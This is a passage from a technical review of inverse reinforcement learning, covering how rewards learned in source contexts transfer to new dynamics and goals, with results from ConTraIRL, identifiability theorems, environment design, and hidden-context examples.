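The last two assumptions are demanding. In the swimmer example, the source experts who used only joint 1 swam backward, and the experts who swam forward used only joint 2. No policy can visit the same states as both groups, so the match has to hold between encodings that exclude the other factor. The encoders learn from the source pairs what to remove, and they may not remove it correctly for states that arise only in a new pair. The corollary also compares the policy with source experts, so it does not show whether a policy that resembles both groups would earn a high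 return in the target context.

### Results with a fifth of a target trajectory

Gui and colleagues compared ConTraIRL with six other methods, four of which appear in the table. PCIL rewards similarity to expert states, SFM matches the expert's successor features, and C-AIRL is adversarial IRL with an observed context. These three receive the dynamics and the goal as one joint label. TraIRL (Gui and Doshi, 2025, *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*) learns a single representation shared by all source contexts. A score of 1 equals the expert's return.

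| Method | Ant | Cheetah | Walker | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConTraIRL | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| PCIL | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| SFM | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| C-AIRL | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| TraIRL | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| ConTraIRL with one joint encoder | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.58 | |

ConTraIRL scored highest in every case, beating the strongest alternative by 0.03 to 0.07. The other two methods, both designed for changes in dynamics, scored between 0.52 and 0.89.

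Replacing ConTraIRL's two encoders with one that handles dynamics and goal jointly reduced the score on the ant from 0.93 to 0.27. This ablation shows mainly that ConTraIRL's own losses work badly without the split. It does not show that recombination needs a factored representation, because PCIL also treats the context as a whole and scored 0.89 on the same task. One possible reason for the drop is that a joint encoder has to distinguish 56 ant contexts in each phase, whereas the separate encoders have to distinguish only 14 bodies and four directions.

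*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) suggests another possible reason. It studies kernel models, a simplified stand-in for neural networks, and proves that for inputs with two parts, such a model can respond to an unseen pair only by adding one value for each part. On training pairs, the model can also use a value specific to the pair, and any part of the answer stored in that value is missing for new pairs. In one example, a model learned every training sum correctly but returned only two-thirds of the right answer for new pairs. ConTraIRL's reward has no term for the pair, while a joint encoder can easily learn one. But the theory also predicts that this problem shrinks as the number of training pairs grows, whereas the ant, which has by far the most source pairs, had the largest drop.

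When Gui and colleagues fixed the goal and varied only the dynamics, using two encoders no longer gave an advantage. ConTraIRL scored 0.97 on all four tasks, and TraIRL scored between 0.96 and 0.98. Gui and Doshi explain that this kind of transfer is easier because an ant's torso moves in much the same way whenever the goal is the same, even though its leg movements depend on which legs work. A reward based on the torso can therefore carry over to an ant with a new set of disabled legs without any demonstrations from that ant. A new goal direction also changes how the torso moves.

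In the last benchmark, a simulated robot arm feeds a person, brings them a drink or scratches an itch, and must avoid a pillar placed in one of ten positions. The three tasks are the goals and the pillar's position counts as the dynamics, so there are 30 pairs. ConTraIRL again achieved higher returns in the target contexts than the competing methods, and it completed the task more often.

### What happens with fewer anchors

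All of these results depend on the anchors. Gui and colleagues varied the number of anchors for the cheetah and kept everything else the same:

| Method | 20% of the trajectory | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConTraIRL | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| SFM | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| C-AIRL | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| TraIRL | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The source demonstrations covered both parts of each target context throughout, but ConTraIRL still lost nearly three quarters of its score when the anchors fell from 20% to 5% of the trajectory. The other three methods ended up with less than a tenth of the expert's return.

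If an episode has the usual 1,000 steps, the anchors in the 20% setting are about 200 states, or one in every five, which is enough to trace the expert's whole run in some detail. At 5% there are about 50 states, or two to three per phase if they are spread evenly. In the main results, the learner is therefore closer to imitating a thinned-out demonstration of the target task than to inferring the task from its parts.

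The source contexts still contribute something. ConTraIRL's lead over the next-best method grows from 0.05 with 20% of the states to 0.19 with 10% and 0.18 with 5%, so it makes better use of a few anchors than the other methods do. This is the paper's best evidence for factored representations. Training a learner on the anchors alone would show how much of each score comes from recombination.

The policy is also trained in the target context, and the encoders learn from its rollouts there as well as from the anchors. The experiments therefore don't test whether a reward learned from the source pairs alone would transfer. Gui and colleagues found that the learned reward closely tracked the true return during training in the target contexts, which is useful for monitoring progress. But the encoders were trained on those same contexts, so this doesn't show that the reward would work for a pair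 left out of training. Training is also slow. One run on a single workstation took 8 hours for the swimmer, 26 for the ant and 38 for the robot arm.

Gui and colleagues acknowledge that source support guarantees that each factor has occurred before, but not that the source trajectories contain the states that the new pair produces. Source demonstrations can't determine how to represent or reward states missing from them, so the anchors supply this information. They add that transfer without anchors might be possible if the new pair led to the same states as the source pairs, but that fully zero-shot transfer "is outside the scope of this work".

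### Missing pairs and missing states

Zero-shot recombination is possible in other settings. In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to draw two shapes from a description of each. During training, one shape always kept its standard form while the other varied. An ordinary network fitted the training images well, but across all combinations it did worse than always predicting the average image. A network with the correct rule for overlaying the shapes built in explained 95% of the variation across all combinations, including those absent from training.

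Wiedemer and colleagues prove that this works under three main conditions: each component occurs in training (source support), the training combinations are varied enough to reveal every component fully, and the learner knows the rule that combines the components.

For rewards that are sums, the second condition has a simple form. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, study image classifiers whose scores add one term for each attribute. If v(d, g) = a(d) + b(g), then three corners of a rectangle in the grid fix the fourth:

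v(d, g) = v(d, g′) + v(d′, g) − v(d′, g′).

For any given state and phase, ConTraIRL's reward is a sum of this kind. But none of the swimmer's targets has three source corners. For forward swimming with joint 1, the only source pair with forward swimming uses joint 2, and the remaining corner, joint 2 swimming backward, is itself a target. Adding any amount to the value of "forward" and subtracting it from the value of "joint 2" would leave the total for every source pair unchanged but would change the total for joint 1 swimming forward by that amount. The additive form therefore can't explain the score of 0.97 on the swimmer. The anchors probably supply the missing constraint, though training each encoder on its own factor may help.

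The cheetah's grid doesn't have this problem. For walking forward on the front leg, the other three corners can be running backward on the front leg, walking forward on both legs and running backward on both legs, and all three are source contexts. The cheetah still scored only 0.27 when the anchors were cut to 5% of the target trajectory. One likely reason is that another assumption behind the rectangle rule fails. Mahajan and colleagues assume that every input can occur in every context, so that a learner can compare the same input across the three known corners. A cheetah walking on its front leg may pass through postures that no source expert adopted, and for those postures there are no known values to add and subtract.

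A reward that captured only the goal would avoid much of this difficulty. In Gui and colleagues' formal model, the dynamics change how the body responds to actions, and the goal determines what the agent should achieve. A learner that inferred from the source contexts that "forward" means forward speed could reward that speed in any body, even in unfamiliar postures. ConTraIRL's reward instead measures resemblance to experts, and half of it concerns experts with the same body, so it depends on the states those experts visited.

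## What demonstrations determine about the reward in an unseen context

ConTraIRL needed states from the target context because its source demonstrations did not fully determine the reward. Every IRL method has this problem to some degree. Many rewards fit the training demonstrations equally well but can differ in a new context. How much of the reward remains undetermined depends on what varied during training.

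### One context leaves a free number for every state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit one expert in one environment. They assume that the learner already knows everything else: the transition probabilities T, the discount factor γ and the expert's exact policy π. The expert maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, so it takes every action with some probability. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

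r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

makes π optimal, with v as its value function. No other reward does.

With 20 states and 5 actions, a reward has 100 entries. The policy determines only 80 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and the other 20 are the free values of v. Someone who walks to a door may like the door or what is behind it, and we can't tell which from the policy alone. The terms in v are a form of potential-based shaping, so a wrong v doesn't change the best policy while the dynamics stay the same. Under new dynamics, the old terms no longer cancel along a trajectory and can change the best policy.

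### What a second environment adds

Suppose the learner also sees an expert with the same reward in a second environment, with transition probabilities T̃ and discount factor γ̃. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′), for every s and a,

holds only when w or w̃ is constant. They proved that the two policies then determine the reward up to an added constant, which never affects behaviour. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a plainer reading: the condition fails if some shaping in the first environment and some shaping in the second change the reward in exactly the same way.

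*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a test that a computer can run. The test checks the rank of a matrix with one row for each state and action, containing the coefficients of w and w̃ in the equation above. With |S| states, the matrix has 2|S| columns, and the two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if its rank is 2|S| − 1. The rank can't be any higher, because constants always solve the equation.

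*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a small example. In a version with two rooms, A and B, the expert earns 1 for each step in room B and may press a button at every step. Here γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. In the first environment, the next room is A with probability 75% whatever the expert does. In the second, that probability is 25%, but pressing the button in room A raises it by β.

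If β = 0, the button does nothing in either environment. The expert presses it with probability 1/2, so its choices don't reveal that it likes room B, and the matrix has rank 2. For any β above 0, the rank is 3, which is 2 × 2 − 1, so the condition holds. With β = 0.5, the expert presses the button in room A 36% of the time, while an expert who liked room A would press it 65% of the time. With β = 0.01, the figures are 49.8% and 50.2%. The condition still holds, but a learner would need to see about 50,000 choices in room A for the gap to reach twice the standard error.

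If the learner knows that the reward depends only on the state, it doesn't need a second environment, provided that the actions differ enough in where they lead. Specifically, subtracting each other action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacking the differences must give a matrix of rank |S| − 1. The second environment in the two-room example meets this condition for any β above 0.

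Features help in a similar way. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest, with 400 combinations of capital and productivity as its states. With two experts facing different levels of volatility, the matrix had a rank of 552, short of the required 799. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three accounting features, which added three columns to the matrix. The rank rose to the full 803, and the learner recovered the reward exactly.

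Demonstrations could not determine the unrestricted reward because productivity changes regardless of what the firm does. Rolland and colleagues proved that when the state includes such a variable, no number of experts can determine an arbitrary reward. Adding a bonus that depends only on productivity doesn't change the expert's behavior, because the expert can't influence productivity.

A fixed context added to the state is a variable of this kind. Demonstrations can show how someone drives when late and when on time, but not how much that person dislikes being late. This missing information matters only for a planner that can change the context, for example by setting off earlier.

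These theorems also assume that all the experts share one reward. A context that changes only the road surface fits this assumption and provides a useful second environment. If a context changes the goal, it adds unknowns as well as data, so the learner has to assume something about how the goals are related.

### When the learner knows how the task changes the reward

The strongest such assumption is that the learner already knows what the context adds. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a person who performs many tasks. Each task adds a known reward R, such as points for parking the car, to a hidden reward θ that stays the same across tasks, such as courtesy to other drivers. Two versions of θ lead to the same behaviour in every possible task if and only if they differ by a constant. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement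 Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) calls this ambiguity representational and distinguishes it from experimental ambiguity, which further environments can remove.

If the learner may design the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. In every state, the person can either stay forever or move to a reference state where the total reward is 0. The person stays only if θ(s) + R(s) is at least 0, so each answer halves the range of possible values of θ(s). The learner can search all states at once by choosing R(s) separately for each. Seven tasks locate every θ(s) between −1 and 1 to within 0.01, however many states there are.

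The result is weaker if the learner can't choose the tasks and the person only corrects its mistakes, where a mistake is a policy more than ε worse than the best one. With d unknown reward parameters, an ellipsoid method much like COIRL's makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes. Amin and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee fewer than order d log(1/ε). But a learner that makes few mistakes may still not have found θ. If the same task comes up every day, the learner soon performs it perfectly and then learns nothing more about the person.

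### Two linear maps with zero loss

In contextual IRL, the learner has to discover how the context changes the reward, and perfect performance in training may not show that it has. In COIRL's worked example, the fast policy has feature expectations (8, 3) for speed and safety, and the careful one has (4, 9). With the true weights (c₁, c₂), where c₁ + c₂ = 1, the fast policy is better by 4c₁ − 6c₂ = 10c₁ − 6, so the expert switches to it when c₁ passes 0.6.

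Suppose that all the training contexts have c₁ between 0.2 and 0.5, and that the expert drives carefully in every one. The true map has zero loss. So does the constant map that returns the weights (0, 1), because careful driving is worth 9 under those weights and fast driving is worth 3. Both maps are linear in the context. At c₁ = 0.8, the expert drives fast, which is worth 7. The constant map still leads to careful driving, which is worth only 5 in that context.

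More demonstrations from the same range don't help, since they all show careful driving. COIRL's descent doesn't help either, because its subgradient is zero as soon as the learner's policies match the expert's, so the learner keeps whichever zero-loss map it reaches first.

Let p be the learned advantage of the fast policy at c₁ = 1 and q its advantage at c₁ = 0. For c₁ between 0 and 1, a linear map gives an advantage of c₁p + (1 − c₁)q. The true map has p = 4 and q = −6, and the constant map has −6 for both. If q is negative, the loss is zero whenever p is at most −q, so the learned switch to the fast policy can lie anywhere from 0.5 upwards or not exist. If q is positive, a map can fit all the training contexts and still make the fast policy better for the most cautious drivers, at c₁ = 0, as happens with p = −8 and q = 1.

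Demonstrations from a wider range of contexts are the most reliable remedy. One demonstration at c₁ = 0.8 rules out the constant map and places the learned switch between 0.5 and 0.8. Each further demonstration from the middle of the remaining interval halves that interval, as in Amin and colleagues' binary search.

An inconsistent expert can also reveal the difference. Suppose the expert chooses each policy with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, as in maximum-entropy IRL:

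| c₁ | True advantage of the fast policy | Fast driving under the true map | Fast driving under the constant map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 26.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | +2 | 88.1% | 0.2% |

The log-odds of fast driving equal its advantage. From the frequencies at 0.2 and 0.5, the learner can calculate advantages of −4 and −1, draw a straight line through them and predict +2 at 0.8. This extrapolation works even though the expert prefers careful driving in every training context. It needs plenty of data because fast driving is rare at 0.2. With 1,000 demonstrations in each of the two contexts, the standard error of the prediction is about 0.28.

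Demonstrations can determine the whole matrix W in the same way. If no combination of the features amounts to shaping, a noisy expert's policy determines the weights in each training context, and the weights in d linearly independent contexts determine all d rows of W.

This method depends heavily on why the expert is inconsistent. Suppose the expert always intends to drive carefully in the training contexts but slips 5% of the time, regardless of the context. The log-odds of a slip are then −2.9 in every training context. A learner that assumes the exponential model will infer that the context has no effect and fit a constant map.

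The remaining option is to assume more about the mapping. A designer might know that the first context entry affects only the weight on speed and the second only the weight on safety, so the weights are (ac₁, bc₂) with a and b positive. This assumption excludes the constant map, but the switch could still be anywhere above 0.5, depending on the ratio of a to b. The designer would also have to know that a = b to place the switch at 0.6.

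Linearity is such an assumption, and the training data can't confirm it outside their range. If the true weight on speed stopped rising at c₁ = 0.5 and the weight on safety stopped falling there, the expert would make the same choices between 0.2 and 0.5, with the same frequencies, as under linear weights. This expert would still prefer careful driving at 0.8.

### New dynamics expose a wrong reward

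A change in the dynamics can separate rewards that looked equivalent in training, even when the goal stays the same. In the two-room example with a small β, a learner could return the true reward with its sign reversed, which gives −1 for each step in room B. This reward fits the expert's behavior perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second.

Now consider a third environment, where nobody can leave room B, and pressing the button in room A keeps the agent there while not pressing it leads to B. Under the true reward, the best policy moves from A to B with a probability of 79% at each step. Under the learned reward, the figure is 4%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report a loss of about 4.81 in discounted value. (The transition law printed in their paper for this environment appears to contain a misprint; the version here reproduces their figure.)

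They call a reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if its optimal policy loses at most ε under the true reward, for any dynamics in the set. To predict transferability, they replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. In any one environment, the changes to the reward that don't affect the optimal policy form a subspace, like a plane through the origin. Demonstrations from two training environments can't rule out changes that lie in both subspaces, and can barely rule out changes that lie close to both. Every such subspace contains the constant rewards, so they use the second principal angle, θ₂, to measure how far apart the two subspaces are in the remaining directions.

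The rank condition requires only that θ₂ is above zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a more useful statement: if both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, that reward is ε-transferable to all possible dynamics, with

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where η and σ are constants of the problem. Reducing the angle from 60 degrees to 6 makes the guarantee about 91 times weaker. Cao and colleagues had already warned that their result would be unstable in practice if the underlying equations were close to having extra solutions.

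The formula is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for certifying a reward, because its constants can be very large. With the usual entropy term, they include a factor of exp(2R / ((1 − γ)λ)), where R is the largest reward. This factor is about 485 million if γ = 0.9 and R = λ.

With only one training environment, the guarantee covers only new environments with similar dynamics. The possible loss grows with the largest principal angle between the training environment and the new one, however many demonstrations the learner has.

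Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory on a grid where wind pushes the agent off course. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the learner had to plan for either a south wind or still air with the actions swapped around. Stronger training winds gave larger angles and better transfer in both cases. Neither test environment lies between the two training ones, so the learner had to extrapolate to new dynamics while the goal stayed fixed.

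A learner can sometimes act well in a new environment without identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues say that two environments generalise to a third if every reward that fits the experts in the first two leads to an optimal policy in the third. This holds exactly when observing an expert in the third environment would rule out no further rewards, which means that adding that expert must raise the rank of their matrix by |S|. In their windy grid, the state included the current wind direction, which made the reward impossible to determine. Experts under four wind distributions were still enough to train an optimal agent for any other distribution.

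### Choosing where the expert should demonstrate

These results suggest choosing training environments deliberately. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) gives the example of a maze with three goal squares and some lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always walks to the nearest goal, so the learner never finds out about the other two. Moving the walls makes the expert reveal them.

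Their method keeps a probability distribution over rewards. For each candidate maze, it finds the policy with the lowest expected loss under that distribution, then picks the maze where this lowest loss is highest. Suppose a square is equally likely to be grass, with a reward of 0, or lava, with a reward of −10. In one maze, the agent can avoid the square without giving up any reward, so the best policy loses nothing. In another, the detour reduces the reward by 4. Compared with the better route, crossing the square loses 6 if it is lava, or 3 on average, and the detour loses 4 if the square is grass, or 2 on average. The lowest expected loss is therefore 2, so the learner asks for a demonstration in this second maze, where it can tell from the expert's route whether the square is grass or lava. If the lowest expected loss is zero in every maze, planning with the average reward under the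 distribution is already optimal in all of them.

Villin and colleagues instead choose the dynamics that reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They calculate how much each possible change in the reward would change the expert's policy under given dynamics. For dynamics outside the available set, they prove a bound on the loss with two terms. The first is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from parts of the reward that none of the available dynamics reveal, so more demonstrations do not reduce it.

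The experiment tested the idea on random MDPs with 20 states, using 100 demonstrations from a set of ten training environments. The table shows the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100. In the first column, the training environments differed from one another to a similar degree, while in the second, some were alike and others were unlike the rest.

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
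|---|---|---|
| Choosing by information from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Choosing environments by information helped most when they differed unevenly, because taking turns then wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. The last two rows show that, with a single training environment, a recovered reward transferred worse than a copied policy. The usual argument for IRL over cloning therefore fails when the dynamics never varied in training.

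In a further test with 100 random mazes, choosing mazes by information took 20 demonstrations to match the performance that taking turns reached with 100. Choosing by information often picked unsolvable mazes. These are informative because an expert who follows the entropy model wanders at random when no goal is in reach, which shows that the accessible squares are all equally good. Kleine Buening and colleagues' criterion tends to avoid such mazes, because no policy does much better than any other in them. A real person might give up or search systematically instead of wandering, so the advantage of unsolvable mazes may not carry over to human experts.

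A teacher who already knows the reward can choose the lessons, rather than leaving the choice to the learner. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) developed an algorithm for such a teacher that works across several environments and combines demonstrations with other kinds of feedback. Learners taught this way had substantially lower losses in held-out environments than learners whose teacher spread the same amount of feedback evenly.

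Lazzati and Metelli (2026), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose a compromise between the rewards that fit the available demonstrations, for cases where nobody can collect more. They take a bounded set of these rewards and aim for the average of the policies that the rewards produce in the new environment. They prove that planning with the set's average reward, or centroid, gives exactly this policy, and they derive a formula for the centroid.

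This is less arbitrary than keeping the first reward the learner finds, but it adds no information. For the driver with training contexts from 0.2 to 0.5, if p and q each lie between −1 and 1, a similar average over all the zero-loss pairs gives p = −0.26 and q = −0.51. Both are negative, so the averaged map never recommends fast driving and fails at c₁ = 0.8, as the constant map does.

### A hidden context can reverse the inferred preference

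Varied dynamics help a learner determine the reward only if it knows which dynamics each demonstration came from. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample in which all experts share one reward and a hidden context changes only the dynamics. Two roads leave the start, one pleasant and one unpleasant. In the first context, both reach the destination, and the expert takes the pleasant one. In the second, the pleasant road leads back to the start, so the expert takes the unpleasant one.

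Suppose 10% of the demonstrations come from the first context. A learner that averages over contexts sees the experts on the unpleasant road 90% of the time. If it rewards each place in proportion to how often the experts go there, it gives the unpleasant road nine times the reward of the pleasant one. It then takes the unpleasant road even when both are open. More data from the same mixture only make it more confident in this mistake.

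A learner that infers the context of each demonstration avoids the error. In the first context the driver chooses freely between the roads, so the demonstrations reveal that the pleasant one is better. Those from the second context show only that reaching the destination is worth an unpleasant drive. In a simulated version where the misleading context had a 90% probability, a policy trained on the reward learned this way did as well as one trained on the true reward, and a learner that ignored the context did worse. But Vuorio and colleagues gave their learner the correct probabilities for the hidden context, so the experiment doesn't show that a network could have inferred them.

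Knowing the context of every demonstration still isn't enough if the learner won't know the context when it has to act. In another of their examples, one door hides gold with a reward of 10 and the other hides a tiger with a penalty of 100. The expert knows where the gold is and goes straight to it. A learner that copies the expert without knowing where the gold is picks a door at random, for an average reward of −45 before discounting. Listening at the doors first would carry a penalty of only 1, but the expert never needs to listen, so the demonstrations contain no information about that penalty.

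Vuorio and colleagues therefore have the designer supply the penalty for listening as a prior assumption. As they reduced this penalty, the agent listened longer and found the gold more often, as expected. But when they made listening as rewarding as the gold, the agent never opened a door.
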